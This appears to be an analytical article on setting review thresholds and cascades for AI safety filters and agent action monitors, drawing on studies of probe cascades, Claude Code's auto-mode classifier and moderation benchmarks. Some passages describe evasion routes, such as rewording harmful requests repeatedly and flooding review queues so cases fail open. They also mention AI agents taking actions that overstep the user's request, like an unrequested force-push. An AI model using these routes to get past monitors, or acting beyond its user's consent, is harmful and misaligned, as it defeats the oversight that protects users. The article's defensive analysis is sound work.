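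The type of mistake reviewers make also changes the band. A reviewer who misses 30% of harmful inputs but never blocks a harmless one is worth consulting between 0.05 and 0.19. One who blocks 30% of harmless inputs but never misses a harmful one is worth consulting between 0.06 and 0.57. An operator therefore needs both error rates to set the band, not just a single accuracy figure.

A condition for review in Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, looks simpler. Lonkar's paper is a theoretical framework, without data, for systems that read amounts and dates from invoices and bank statements. If $q$ is the probability that the system's output is correct, $L$ the loss from an error and $r_H$ the chance that an error remains after review, then review is worthwhile when

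$$q < 1 - r_H - \frac{c}{L}$$

With a perfect reviewer, this gives the same band as the table. For inputs the filter would block, $q$ is $p$ and $L$ is 1, so the condition is $p < 0.70$. For inputs it would allow, $q$ is $1-p$ and $L$ is 9, so the condition is $p > 0.03$.

The two results differ once the reviewer makes mistakes. With an error rate of 10%, Lonkar's condition sends blocked inputs to review up to $p = 0.60$. It sends no allowed inputs, because they would need $p > 0.13$ and the filter already blocks from 0.10. This happens because Lonkar uses the same loss for an error by the system and an error by the reviewer. That makes sense for an invoice total, where a wrong value does the same harm whoever made the error. With a safety filter, however, a reviewer can mistakenly allow a harmful input that the filter had blocked, and the loss from a missed harm is nine times the loss from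 a false block. Lonkar's condition gives the right band for a fallible reviewer only when the two errors have the same loss.

### Choosing the two thresholds on labelled data

The review band is defined in probabilities of harm, but a guard's scores may not be accurate probabilities. Of the six overconfident models that Hu tested, the one that needed the smallest correction still had to have its log-odds divided by 2.7. If an operator applied the 0.05–0.33 band to that model's uncorrected scores, the inputs sent to review would have a corrected probability of harm between 0.25 and 0.44, and inputs with a 20% chance of harm would pass without review.

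*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A filter can do the same by setting each end of its band from labelled examples near that end. An operator who doesn't know the error costs can instead limit the share of cases sent to review. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) limits the reject rates and chooses the thresholds that give the highest AUC. Setting limits still implies a judgment about error costs, because an operator who leaves a case with a 5% chance of harm out of review has decided that preventing an expected loss of 0.45 isn't worth a reviewer's time.

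The operator labels a random sample of live inputs and tries many pairs of thresholds on it. For each pair, the operator counts the wrong automatic decisions and the cases that would go to review. The operator discards the pairs that break a limit, picks the cheapest of the rest, and tests it once on a second sample. The second sample matters because the best of many pairs on the first sample will have done well partly by luck.

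Lonkar recommends applying the limit to the upper end of a confidence interval, since a sample with no errors doesn't prove an error rate of zero. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of automatically allowed inputs are harmful, an operator needs 2,995 labelled examples, none of them harmful. A single harmful example raises the requirement to about 4,700. Near-identical examples, such as copies of one spam message, count for less. If no pair of thresholds meets the limits, Lonkar says the system shouldn't act alone and the operator shouldn't relax the limits after seeing the test results.

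Software can do part of this search. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, by Geifman and El-Yaniv, describes a method in which the user sets a level of risk and the classifier rejects as many inputs as needed to meet it with high probability.

### What a cut-off of 0.90 did in a factory test

Developers often pick a round number instead. In *RobustDefect-LLM*, Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya (2026) trained an image classifier to sort photographs of steel surfaces into six types of defect. Their system acted alone only if its confidence was at least 0.90, and sent everything else to a person. They fixed the cut-off before the final test without trying to optimise it.

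The classifier was right on 268 of the 270 test images. The cut-off nevertheless sent 237 of them, or 88%, to review.

| Confidence | Images | Errors | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.60 | 14 | 2 | Review |
| 0.60 to 0.90 | 223 | 0 | Review |
| 0.90 and above | 33 | 0 | Automatic |

Both errors went to review, but this took about 118 reviews per error. A cut-off of 0.60 would have caught both with 14 reviews in total.

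Hellman and Raviv's limit shows that the classifier was underconfident. With an error rate of 0.74%, a calibrated classifier could have put at most 7.4% of the images, or 20, below a confidence of 0.90. The classifier's average confidence was 80%, which would imply about 54 errors if it were calibrated, but it made only two. Many guard models are overconfident instead, and for the most overconfident of them the same cut-off would send very few cases to review.

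These results don't justify a cut-off of 0.60 either. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya introduced that figure only to analyse the results, and two errors are too few for choosing a threshold. The 33 automatic decisions were all correct, but the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy starts at 89%, well below the classifier's 99% accuracy on all the images. The test therefore can't show that review made the automatic decisions safer. The images were also clean. Accuracy fell to 88% with mild blur, noise and brightness changes, and to 39% with stronger changes, so an operator would have to recheck any threshold under factory conditions.

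The system also had a second trigger, which called for review if the two highest class probabilities were less than 0.10 apart. It could never add a case, because the first trigger already caught every case whose highest probability was below 0.90. When the highest is at least 0.90, the others add up to at most 0.10, so the gap is at least 0.80.

### Triggers for severity and missing evidence

Some actions are so harmful if they go wrong that they need review at almost any score. Suppose an AI agent proposes to delete a customer's database, and a wrongful deletion would cost 1,000 times as much as a wrongful block. With a perfect reviewer and the same review cost as before, review is worthwhile once the probability that the deletion is wrongful reaches 0.0003. Few operators have enough labelled data to tell 0.0003 from 0.003, so the practical rule is to require human approval for every such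 deletion.

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers who build AI agents, describes a trigger of this kind. A developer can mark a tool, such as one that cancels orders, as needing approval. The agent pauses whenever it tries to use that tool and continues after a person approves or rejects the call. The guide also recommends putting a check next to the tool that performs the action, because input checks in OpenAI's software run only for the first agent in a chain.

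When the possible harm is severe, blocking can be safer than review. If the reviewer in the database example is wrong 10% of the time, the review band runs only from 0.0004 to 0.006. Above that, blocking has a lower expected loss because each mistaken approval could cause a loss of 1,000. This is a reason to forbid some actions outright. For authorised cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends denying credential theft, data exfiltration and attempts to get around the policy, and pausing for approval when an action is ambiguous or high-risk.

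Missing evidence needs its own trigger for review because the score may look just as confident without it. For example, a guard can give a high risk score even when it assigns almost no probability to either label, so an operator could send an input to review whenever the two labels together receive little probability. Other possible triggers are a language the guard wasn't trained on, a message too long for it to read in full, or an attachment it can't open. For financial documents, Lonkar sends a case to review or quarantine if required evidence is missing, a sum doesn't add up or the currency is unrecognised. Lonkar also warns against filling in a missing confidence score, since a missing score is different from zero.

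Whether review helps in such cases depends on what the reviewer can see. A reviewer who gets only the text of the phone request can't tell the owner from a thief any better than the guard can. The rest of the conversation might show which one is asking, or the reviewer could ask the user. Lonkar suggests giving reviewers the system's reading together with the part of the original document it came from, so they can check one against the other.

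### When a review times out

A system needs a default for cases that nobody reviews in time. For software agents in cybersecurity, OpenAI recommends failing closed, which means blocking the action if review times out or becomes unavailable. Failing open would let the action proceed.

When the costs are known, the best fallback for a review that times out is the decision the filter would have made with a single threshold. Take an input with a 5% chance of harm and the original costs of 1 and 9. Allowing it costs 0.45 on average, and a perfect review costs 0.30. Suppose 20% of reviews time out, and those reviews add no cost of their own. The average cost is then 0.33 if the fallback is to allow and 0.43 if it is to block, which is only slightly better than allowing the input without review. If half of the reviews time out, blocking by default costs 0.63, which is worse than having no review.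 For an irreversible action, the single threshold is so low that blocking is nearly always the better fallback.

People can exploit the queue under either default. If cases fail open, someone can flood the queue with borderline messages and slip a harmful one through when reviewers fall behind. If cases fail closed, the same flood blocks ordinary users. Giving severe cases priority and limiting how many reviews one account can trigger would reduce both problems. The operator also has to consider delay, because a post can often wait an hour for review, but a chatbot's user will probably have left by then.

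### Two boundaries instead of one

With a review band, a small change in score can still move a case between automatic approval and review at the lower end, or between review and an automatic block at the upper end. If traffic is as dense at both ends as it was at the single threshold, 3.2% of cases change treatment when users reword them, instead of 1.6%.

Many of these changes don't affect the outcome. When a rewording moves an input with a 3% chance of harm from approval to review, a perfect reviewer will still approve it 97% of the time. When a rewording moves an input at the upper end of the review range, 0.70, from blocking to review, a perfect reviewer will still block it 70% of the time. With such reviewers, the final outcome would change in about 0.5% of all cases.

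Reviewers' mistakes can reverse this improvement. Suppose reviewers err 10% of the time, independently, and each wording goes to a different person. Two reviewers will then disagree on 18% of the cases they both see, however stable the score is. Together with the changes at the two ends of the band, these disagreements would make the final outcome differ between wordings in about 3% of all cases, nearly twice the rate without review. The band still lowers the total cost in this example, because the filter was making serious mistakes near its threshold. Real reviewers tend to find the same cases hard, so their errors would overlap and they would disagree less often.

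A direct flip from allow to block has to cross the whole band. For the band from 0.05 to 0.33, the score has to move by at least 2.3 units of log-odds, which is almost six times the noise model's standard deviation of 0.4. Under that model, this would practically never happen. The band from 0.09 to 0.12 protects much less because it is only 0.29 units wide. About a quarter of rewordings would move an input from just below this band to above it.

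The band also makes it harder to get a harmful request past the filter by rewording it. With a single threshold of 0.10, a request that scores 0.12 has a 97% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. With the band from 0.05 to 0.33, the chance that at least one attempt avoids both review and a block is about 7%. But if each attempt goes to a new reviewer who misses 10% of harmful requests, the chance that at least one gets through rises to 68%. Showing reviewers the user's earlier attempts would make mistaken approvals less likely.

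Rewording a text can still move its score from one side of the review band to the other. Two harmless refusals scored 0.59 and 0.02 on the same guard. A filter that sends scores from 0.05 to 0.33 to reviewers would block the first and allow the second, and no reviewer would see either.

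## Sending uncertain cases to a stronger automated check first

Human review is slow and expensive, and many cases near the threshold are hard only for the cheap model that scored them. The fourth view is that a stronger model should check these cases next, and people should review only the ones it can't resolve.

An automated second check is worth running on more cases than human review because it costs less. In the earlier example, a reviewer who erred 10% of the time was worth consulting when the probability of harm was between 0.05 and 0.33. An automated check with the same error rate and almost no cost is worth running when that probability is between about 0.01 and 0.50. This assumes that the second model is as accurate on inputs that are hard for the first as it is on other inputs.

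### The Gemini cascade

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The first stage is a probe, a small classifier that takes as input Gemini's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a prompt. Because Gemini computes these anyway, running the probe takes less than a ten-thousandth of the compute needed to have a language model classify the prompt.

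The cascade follows the two-threshold rule. It accepts the probe's verdict when the score is very low or very high, and otherwise sends the prompt to Gemini 2.5 Flash for a yes-or-no verdict. To find the thresholds, the team starts by sending every prompt to the language model, then moves prompts to the probe from both ends of the score range. At each step, it moves the prompts that add the least error per call saved. The two ends don't affect each other, so the middle range doesn't have to be centered on the probe's own threshold.

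When about 8% of prompts went to Flash, the cascade had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can beat Flash at about one-fiftieth of its cost. But if every prompt cost the same, sending 8% of them to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all. The 8% and one-fiftieth figures may describe different settings, or the prompts sent to Flash may be shorter than average. An appendix puts the share of prompts sent to Flash at about 3%.

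The table shows the errors of the two stages when each works alone.

| Test set | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts, flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary very long prompts, flagged | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions, flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations, flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short attacks, missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts, missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
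| Attacks spread over a conversation, missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks, missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks from automated red-teaming, missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Published weighted error | 2.6% | 2.0% |

The weighted error weights false positives on ordinary prompts by 50, false positives on harmless security material by 2, and missed attacks by 5. Applying these weights to the rates in the table gives 4.2% and 3.1%, so the published averages must involve further data or weighting. The two stages rank in the same order either way.

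These weights apply to error rates, so when attacks are rare, one missed attack counts for much more than one false block, even though the missed-attack rate has a tenth of the weight. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack. In 100,000 requests, one percentage point of false positives is about 1,000 blocked requests, while ten points of missed attacks is one of the 10 attacks. The weights would therefore count one missed attack as being as bad as 1,000 false blocks.

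Which stage is stronger also depends on how errors are weighted. Under an earlier version that gave missed attacks a weight of 1, the probe had an error of 0.9% and Flash had an error of 1.3%.

The evidence that the cascade is cheaper than Flash is much stronger than the evidence that it is more accurate. The confidence intervals of most settings overlap, and Kramár and colleagues advise caution about ranking them. They also drew the cost-error curve from the test data, and the lowest point on such a curve usually looks better than it would on new data. They consider this acceptable because they varied only one parameter. A modest measurement error would not erase a cost saving of this size, but it might erase an accuracy difference of a fraction of a percentage point.

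### Rechecking only the blocks

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 93% of these requests, and many stopped reading them closely. Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which a two-stage classifier decides instead.

Reading files, searching, and editing files inside the project need no check. For most other actions, stage 1 is instructed to err towards blocking and gives a one-token verdict. The action runs if stage 1 allows it. Otherwise, stage 2 receives the same input and reasons step by step before deciding. Both stages use Claude Sonnet 4.6, so stage 2 is stronger only because it reasons.

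Auto mode blocks an action only if both stages decide against it. Stage 2 can cancel a block but can't add one, which fixes the direction in which each error rate can move. If $\text{FPR}_1$ and $\text{FNR}_1$ are the false positive and false negative rates of stage 1, then

$$\text{FPR} = \text{FPR}_1 \times P(\text{stage 2 blocks} \mid \text{harmless, flagged})$$

$$\text{FNR} = \text{FNR}_1 + (1-\text{FNR}_1) \times P(\text{stage 2 allows} \mid \text{harmful, flagged})$$

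The first line multiplies $\text{FPR}_1$ by at most 1, so false positives cannot rise, and the second adds at least 0 to $\text{FNR}_1$, so false negatives cannot fall. Anthropic reports a fall in false positives and a rise in false negatives.

| Test set | Measure | Stage 1 alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from staff use | False positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that overstepped the user's request | False negative rate | 6.6% | 17% |
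| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | False negative rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

By these formulas, stage 2 cleared about 95% of the harmless actions that stage 1 had flagged, about 11% of the flagged actions that overstepped, and 4% of the flagged leaks. The 17% miss rate is imprecise, since nine misses out of 52 are compatible with a true rate from 9% to 30%.

If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then over 100,000 actions stage 2 would prevent about 8,100 wrongful blocks and let through about ten additional dangerous actions. That is worthwhile unless missing a dangerous action is more than about 780 times as bad as a wrongful block. A wrongful block does little harm here, because the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the task, but losing a production database could easily be worse than 780 wrongful blocks.

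In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A larger model might not help much either, because it would still lack information about what the user meant.

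### One-sided and two-sided cascades

Auto mode gives only blocks a second check, which amounts to the two-threshold rule without the upper threshold. When harm is rare, removing that threshold adds few calls. In the first example, rechecking every block would take 2,880 calls for 100,000 requests, and the first filter could no longer block a harmless request on its own.

In Gemini's two-sided cascade, the language model can change a pass to a block or a block to a pass, so both error rates can be lower than with the probe alone at a single threshold. It can do this only when the probe's score is in the middle range, so it can't correct the probe's confident mistakes at either end.

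Auto mode's two stages together miss more dangerous actions than stage 1 alone, which blocks unusually readily. They might well miss fewer than a single-stage classifier that blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, but Anthropic doesn't report that comparison. A one-sided cascade depends heavily on a cautious first stage, because later stages don't review the actions it allows.

### When auto mode asks the user

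After Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it stops and the user decides. If there is no user to ask, the process ends.

Chance false positives should rarely trigger this rule. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, 20 wrongful blocks would take about 5,000 harmless checked actions. Three in a row would be extremely rare if the errors were independent, but they probably aren't, because an agent that retries a task often proposes similar actions and the classifier could repeat the same mistake.

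The rule counts blocks, so it can't catch a dangerous action that the classifier allows. If an agent tried three dangerous actions, each with an independent 17% chance of passing, at least one would pass 43% of the time. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports fewer harmful actions with auto mode than with manual approval. Anthropic warns, however, against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure.

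### How many labels an escalation threshold needs

In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested a cascade that mainly judges which of two answers is better. Its first stage is Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. If Jev's confidence reaches a threshold, its verdict is final. Otherwise, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra judges the pair without access to Jev's verdict and makes the final decision.

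With a threshold of 0.9, chosen before the test, the cascade escalated 31% of 1,610 pairs. It was right on 93.4% of all pairs and cost 41% as much as GPT-6 Astra alone, which was right on 92.5%. In a live run on some of the same pairs, the median time was 0.18 seconds when Jev's verdict was final and 2.5 seconds when the pair went to GPT-6 Astra. A chatbot's users would notice the 2.5-second delay, but only on uncertain cases.

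A threshold can fail when the labelled examples used to choose it don't represent the cases it will be used on. When another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was the second stage, the same selection method gave a threshold of 0.7. The cascade then lost 4.8 percentage points of accuracy on JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions about reasoning, mathematics, code and knowledge. Only 32 of the 96 pairs used to choose the threshold came from JudgeBench.

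Li and colleagues propose a safer selection rule. For each labelled example, let $d$ be 1 if the cascade is right and the stronger model alone is wrong, −1 if it is the other way round, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The operator picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

$$\bar{d} - 1.645\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}} \ge -0.02$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the average of $d$, $s_d$ is its standard deviation and $n$ is the number of examples. The left side is a pessimistic estimate of how accuracy changes, so the rule aims to keep the loss within two percentage points.

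They simulated the choice 2,000 times with different samples of labelled pairs and counted how often the cascade lost more than two points on the remaining pairs.

| How the operator chooses the threshold | Labels | Chance of losing more than two points |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in accuracy | Any number tested | 40–50% |
| Pessimistic estimate | 96 or 192 | about 5% |
| Pessimistic estimate, separate threshold for each benchmark | 96 | 0.6% |
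| Pessimistic estimate, separate threshold for each benchmark | 192 | 0.1% |

More labels didn't help an operator who used the average, because that rule accepts a threshold right at the limit. About 100 labels were enough with the pessimistic estimate. In a live test on two new sets of pairs, with 100 labels for each, the rule chose strict thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99. The cascade matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy of 90.2%, but escalated 74% of pairs and saved only a quarter of the cost.

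With 100 labels, the rule rejects a threshold if the cascade does worse than the stronger model on one example and better on none, because the estimate is then −2.6 points. If both are right on the same examples, $s_d$ is zero and the threshold passes, but that result is still compatible with the cascade doing worse on up to 3% of future cases.

Overall accuracy is too weak a test for a safety filter. If 1% of requests are harmful, a cascade that allowed every harmful request would lose at most one percentage point of accuracy, well within the limit. The operator should therefore apply the rule to harmful and harmless inputs separately. Finding 100 harmful examples by random sampling would mean labelling about 10,000 requests, so in practice the operator would need another source, such as user reports, which might miss harm that users don't notice.

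### When both stages make the same mistake

A second model can't correct an error it also makes. The net number of errors a cascade removes is the number of first-stage mistakes the second stage corrects, minus the number of correct decisions it overturns.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev and Decider, a similar model from Perplexity, with three of the cheaper language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and found a large overlap in their errors. All five models judged the same 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, taken from essays, chatbot replies and exam answers. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its mistake, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

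Cascades built from these models therefore gained little accuracy. Even with the best thresholds picked after the fact, they beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. With more expensive models as the second stage, the largest gain was 1.7 points. Most of the benefit was lower cost, since the language models cost between 16 and 357 times as much as the first-stage models.

Some of the overlap may come from the labels. On all seven sets with graded scales, the models agreed with one another more than with the human raters, which could happen if the raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria. The 96.0% figure also includes confident errors, which a cascade would not escalate. It suggests that a wider middle range would not have fixed those errors, but it doesn't measure the overlap on uncertain cases.

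On JudgeBench, where answers are objectively right or wrong, Li and colleagues found much less overlap. Jev made 75 errors on 350 pairs. GPT-6 Astra, the stronger model, repeated 15 of them and corrected the other 60, and it overturned only nine of Jev's correct verdicts. The errors were still correlated, since independent errors would have coincided on about five pairs. Reasoning models are better at working out answers, which helps on these questions. Moderation decisions often depend on an unwritten convention or a missing fact, so the models' errors may overlap more there, as they did in Rao and Callison-Burch's test.

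The Gemini results show that a probe and a language model can fail on different attacks. Flash missed 8.7% of known jailbreaks and the probe missed 2.4%, so the probe must have caught some that Flash missed, amounting to at least 6.3% of all known jailbreaks. Flash must also have caught some attacks spread over a conversation that the probe missed, amounting to at least 12.7% of all such attacks. These figures don't show how many of the attacks that only one of them caught fall in the middle range, where the cascade can use the difference.

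*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. The paper's probe detects conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as those about medical problems. The paper tests a cascade that sends the cases closest to the median probe score to a language model, then averages the two scores. At a range of budgets, the cascade did better than the probe or the language model alone. It did so even when the language model was small and less accurate than the probe, which suggests that the two make partly different errors.

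McKenzie and colleagues' selection method would need changing for live traffic. Half of their test inputs were high-stakes, so the median score was probably near the boundary between the two classes. If only 1% of inputs were high-stakes, the median input would be ordinary, and the cascade would escalate the wrong cases. They also discarded inputs that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous, which are the ones a cascade would most need to handle.

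A second model may help more with flips than with consistent errors. In tests of safety judges by Weng and colleagues, less than a fifth of the cases that flipped in either of two smaller judges flipped in both. But the second model's verdicts also vary. If it received 8% of traffic and gave inconsistent verdicts on 6.8% of repeated inputs, as the least consistent of those judges did, it would add flips on about 0.5% of all decisions.

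### Cases left for people

These studies did not test human review of cases that remain uncertain after the second check. Gemini's second stage gives only a yes-or-no verdict, so it can't mark a case as unresolved. A developer could instead get a probability from the second model and have people review cases near its threshold, or have people review cases where the two stages disagree.

Suppose 8,000 of 100,000 requests reach the second model and it leaves 5% of them unresolved. Reviewers would then get 400 cases, compared with 11,400 in the earlier example with a 10% error rate. But neither model would have resolved these 400 cases, and reviewers would probably make more mistakes on them than on the average borderline case. At a reviewer error rate of 30%, review saved almost nothing in that example, so the operator needs to measure reviewers' accuracy on the cases that reach them.

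## Does low confidence find the decisions that are wrong or unstable?

Sending low-confidence cases to human review or a stronger automated check works well only if those cases include most of the wrong and unstable decisions. A decision can be wrong or unstable without being both. A filter might block a harmless post however it is worded, or correctly allow one that it would have blocked in slightly different words.

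### The share of errors among the least confident decisions

Hu ranked each model's decisions by confidence and measured the error rate on the more confident half. It was 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, compared with 13.6% on all the texts, and 33.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 46.4%. The less confident half therefore contained 84% of Qwen's errors but only 64% of Llama's, whereas a random half would have contained 50%. Llama flagged most harmless texts, and its average confidence on harmless texts was roughly 0.88, so its confidence was little help in finding these errors.

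OLMo-2-7B was the best calibrated of Hu's five ranked models, but it ranked its errors poorly. Its error rate, averaged over all possible review rates, was 24.6%, compared with 8.2% for Gemma-2-9B. Part of that gap comes from Gemma's higher accuracy.

Errors are also concentrated among low-confidence results in other tasks. In tests of reasoning problems and AI agents, *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) found that the least confident fifth of results contained half of all errors, so reviewing only that fifth would miss the other half.

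Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested Jev and an open-source alternative, Laya, on several moderation tasks in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*. Both models returned a decision and a separate confidence value. In these tests, they also saw up to five similar posts and the earlier decisions on them. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

| Task | Model | Accuracy on all cases | Cases with confidence of at least 0.8 | Accuracy on those cases | Share of all errors in those cases |
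|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky posts, safe or unsafe | Jev | 86.7% | 71.9% | 94.3% | 31% |
| Tweets, offensive or not | Jev | 73.5% | 54.6% | 85.5% | 30% |
| Social media posts, offensive or normal | Jev | 66.1% | 48.3% | 74.9% | 36% |
| Reddit comments, which rule they break | Jev | 53.6% | 41.0% | 67.6% | 29% |
| Sentences, which Facebook hate-speech policy they break | Jev | 51.0% | 35.5% | 75.8% | 18% |
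| Bluesky posts, safe or unsafe | Laya | 66.0% | 19.2% | 63.4% | 21% |

On the Bluesky posts, an operator who reviewed every case where Jev's confidence was below 0.8 would review 28% of posts and catch 69% of Jev's errors. The same cut-off works less well elsewhere. On three of the five tasks, Jev was right less than 80% of the time when its confidence was 0.8 or more.

Laya's confidence did not help find its wrong decisions on the Bluesky posts. Laya was right on 63.4% of the cases above the confidence cut-off and about 66.6% of those below it, so an operator who reviewed only the cases below it would have left the less accurate group unreviewed. Answering "safe" every time would have been right on 70% of the posts.

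### When reviewing more cases lowers accuracy

Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, gives the condition under which a stricter cut-off can never lower the accuracy of the remaining automatic decisions. Let $c$ be the confidence of a decision. For every pair of cut-offs $a < b$, the condition is

$$P(\text{correct} \mid a \le c < b) \;\le\; P(\text{correct} \mid c \ge b)$$

Raising the cut-off from $a$ to $b$ sends the cases between them to review. If the filter's decisions on those cases are more accurate than its decisions above $b$, the remaining automatic decisions become less accurate on average. This happens with Laya on the Bluesky posts when $a = 0$ and $b = 0.8$.

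The condition depends only on how confidence ranks the cases, so an overconfident filter can still meet it. Doku acknowledges that the condition does little more than restate what confidence is supposed to mean, but an operator can check it by grouping labelled cases by confidence and comparing the groups' accuracy. In one of Doku's tests, a model assigned 10,000 hospital stays to types of care, and its accuracy rose steadily from 23% in the least confident of five groups to 94% in the most confident. Meeting the condition doesn't show that the reviews are worth their cost.

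Doku argues that the condition usually holds when a model is uncertain because it has little data, and often fails when circumstances have changed since training. The evidence for the second claim comes from a model that predicted how many stars a user would give a film, with its confidence based on how many earlier ratings were available.

For users the model had never seen, dropping the least confident quarter of predictions lowered the typical error from 1.057 to 1.012 stars, and the error fell at every step. When the model was trained on earlier ratings and tested on later ones, dropping 10% lowered the error from 1.027 to 1.021, but dropping 25% raised it to 1.035. A count of past ratings can't show whether a user's taste has changed. Updating the cut-offs with recent ratings didn't help, because the confidence values still ranked the cases in the wrong order. Disagreement among five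 versions of the model, trained from different random starting points, was a better signal. Dropping the quarter of predictions with the most disagreement lowered the error from 1.024 to 1.001.

These differences are small, and Doku did not test moderation data or any other dataset that changed over time in this way. A safety filter could have a similar problem when a harmless word becomes a slur or the operator changes a rule. Having trained on many similar texts, the filter would score new ones far from the threshold, but its training labels would be out of date.

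### The same posts in English and in a Tamil-English mix

In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) compared a filter's actions on pairs of posts with the same content. One post in each pair was in English, and the other mixed English with Tamil in Latin letters, as many people write online. The filter was a multilingual language model they had trained to detect hate speech in English.

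A program generated the mixed versions from labelled English posts. The researchers inspected 500 of the pairs by hand and removed about a quarter of the initial set because the quality was poor or the meaning had changed. The final test had 3,017 pairs. Some errors probably remain, so a few of the changes in action may be correct.

The filter allowed posts with a risk score below 0.031, flagged those above 0.80 and sent the rest to review. The team chose these thresholds using 738 English posts and then kept them fixed. This pair sent the fewest posts to review among those that kept missed hate within 5% and false flags within 10%. The team tried no upper threshold below 0.80, where false flags were only 7.3%, so a lower one might have reduced the number of reviews.

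| Result | English | Tamil-English mix | Tamil only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts allowed | 4.0% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Non-hateful posts flagged | 6.9% | 10.4% | 6.0% |
| Posts sent to review | 13.8% | 29.7% | 63.7% |
| Posts treated differently from the English version | | 26.5% | 55.7% |

Mixing the languages changed the action on 26.5% of posts and more than doubled the review rate. Scores mostly rose, so the filter missed less hate but flagged more harmless posts. When the posts were in Tamil alone, nearly two-thirds scored in the review band. Here low confidence was a sign that the filter handled Tamil poorly.

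The next table shows what happened to posts that received each action in English.

| Post, and action on the English version | Mixed version allowed | Mixed version reviewed | Mixed version flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-hateful, allowed | 64.6% | 33.9% | 1.5% |
| Non-hateful, reviewed | 1.9% | 69.8% | 28.3% |
| Non-hateful, flagged | 0.9% | 32.4% | 66.7% |
| Hateful, allowed | 8.6% | 79.3% | 12.1% |
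| Hateful, reviewed | 4.5% | 58.0% | 37.6% |
| Hateful, flagged | 0.3% | 11.2% | 88.5% |

Of the non-hateful posts that the filter allowed in English, it sent 33.9% to review and flagged only 1.5% in the mixed-language version. The change was more harmful for non-hateful posts that a person would have reviewed in English, because the filter automatically flagged 28.3% of them when they mixed languages. One of these flagged posts said there was nothing bad about being a Muslim. This table and the overall rates together suggest that posts that moved from review to an automatic flag account for about four-fifths of the new false flags.

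In the two tables, about 78% of the changes moved a post from an automatic decision into review, 18% moved one out of review, and 4% went directly between allowing and flagging. Sending low-confidence cases to review therefore caught most of the changes on the mixed versions, but it took twice as many reviews.

The English version's score was a poor predictor of whether the action would change. The band contained 13.8% of English posts and only about 18% of those whose action later changed. This comparison somewhat understates the band's usefulness, because the band is so wide (4.8 units of log-odds) that a score can move a long way without leaving it. But an operator who looked only at the English scores would not have known which confident decisions depended on the wording.

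Low confidence can miss the problem completely, as it did with MetaHateBERT, a hate-speech model that the team used without further training. This filter flagged 2.9% of non-hateful posts in English and 43.6% in the mixed versions. Its review rate fell slightly, from 46.3% to 44.3%, so the extra false flags were all confident decisions. Another model, HateBERT, had a flip rate of zero, but only because it sent every post to review in both versions.

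### Disagreement between two versions as a signal

Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues also tested two other ways of choosing posts for review. One sends a post to review if the filter's confidence, meaning the larger class probability, is below 0.965. This is equivalent to a review band from 0.035 to 0.965. The original band had almost the same lower end, but its upper end was 0.80.

The other rule runs both versions of a post through the original band. If both get the same action, the filter takes that action. Otherwise, the post goes to review. The table shows the results for mixed-language posts.

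| Rule | Hateful posts allowed | Non-hateful posts flagged | Review rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original band | 1.1% | 10.4% | 29.7% |
| Confidence below 0.965 | 1.6% | 3.2% | 41.7% |
| Disagreement between versions | 0.3% | 4.6% | 35.5% |

About half the posts in the study were hateful. At that rate, in 1,000 mixed-language posts, the confidence rule would miss about 8 hateful posts and wrongly flag 16, while the disagreement rule would miss 1 or 2 and wrongly flag 23. The two rules make about the same number of errors, but the disagreement rule needs 62 fewer reviews. Missing a hateful post is also the more serious error. If each miss counts as nine wrong flags, the errors add up to about 88 wrong flags under the confidence rule and 37 under the disagreement rule.

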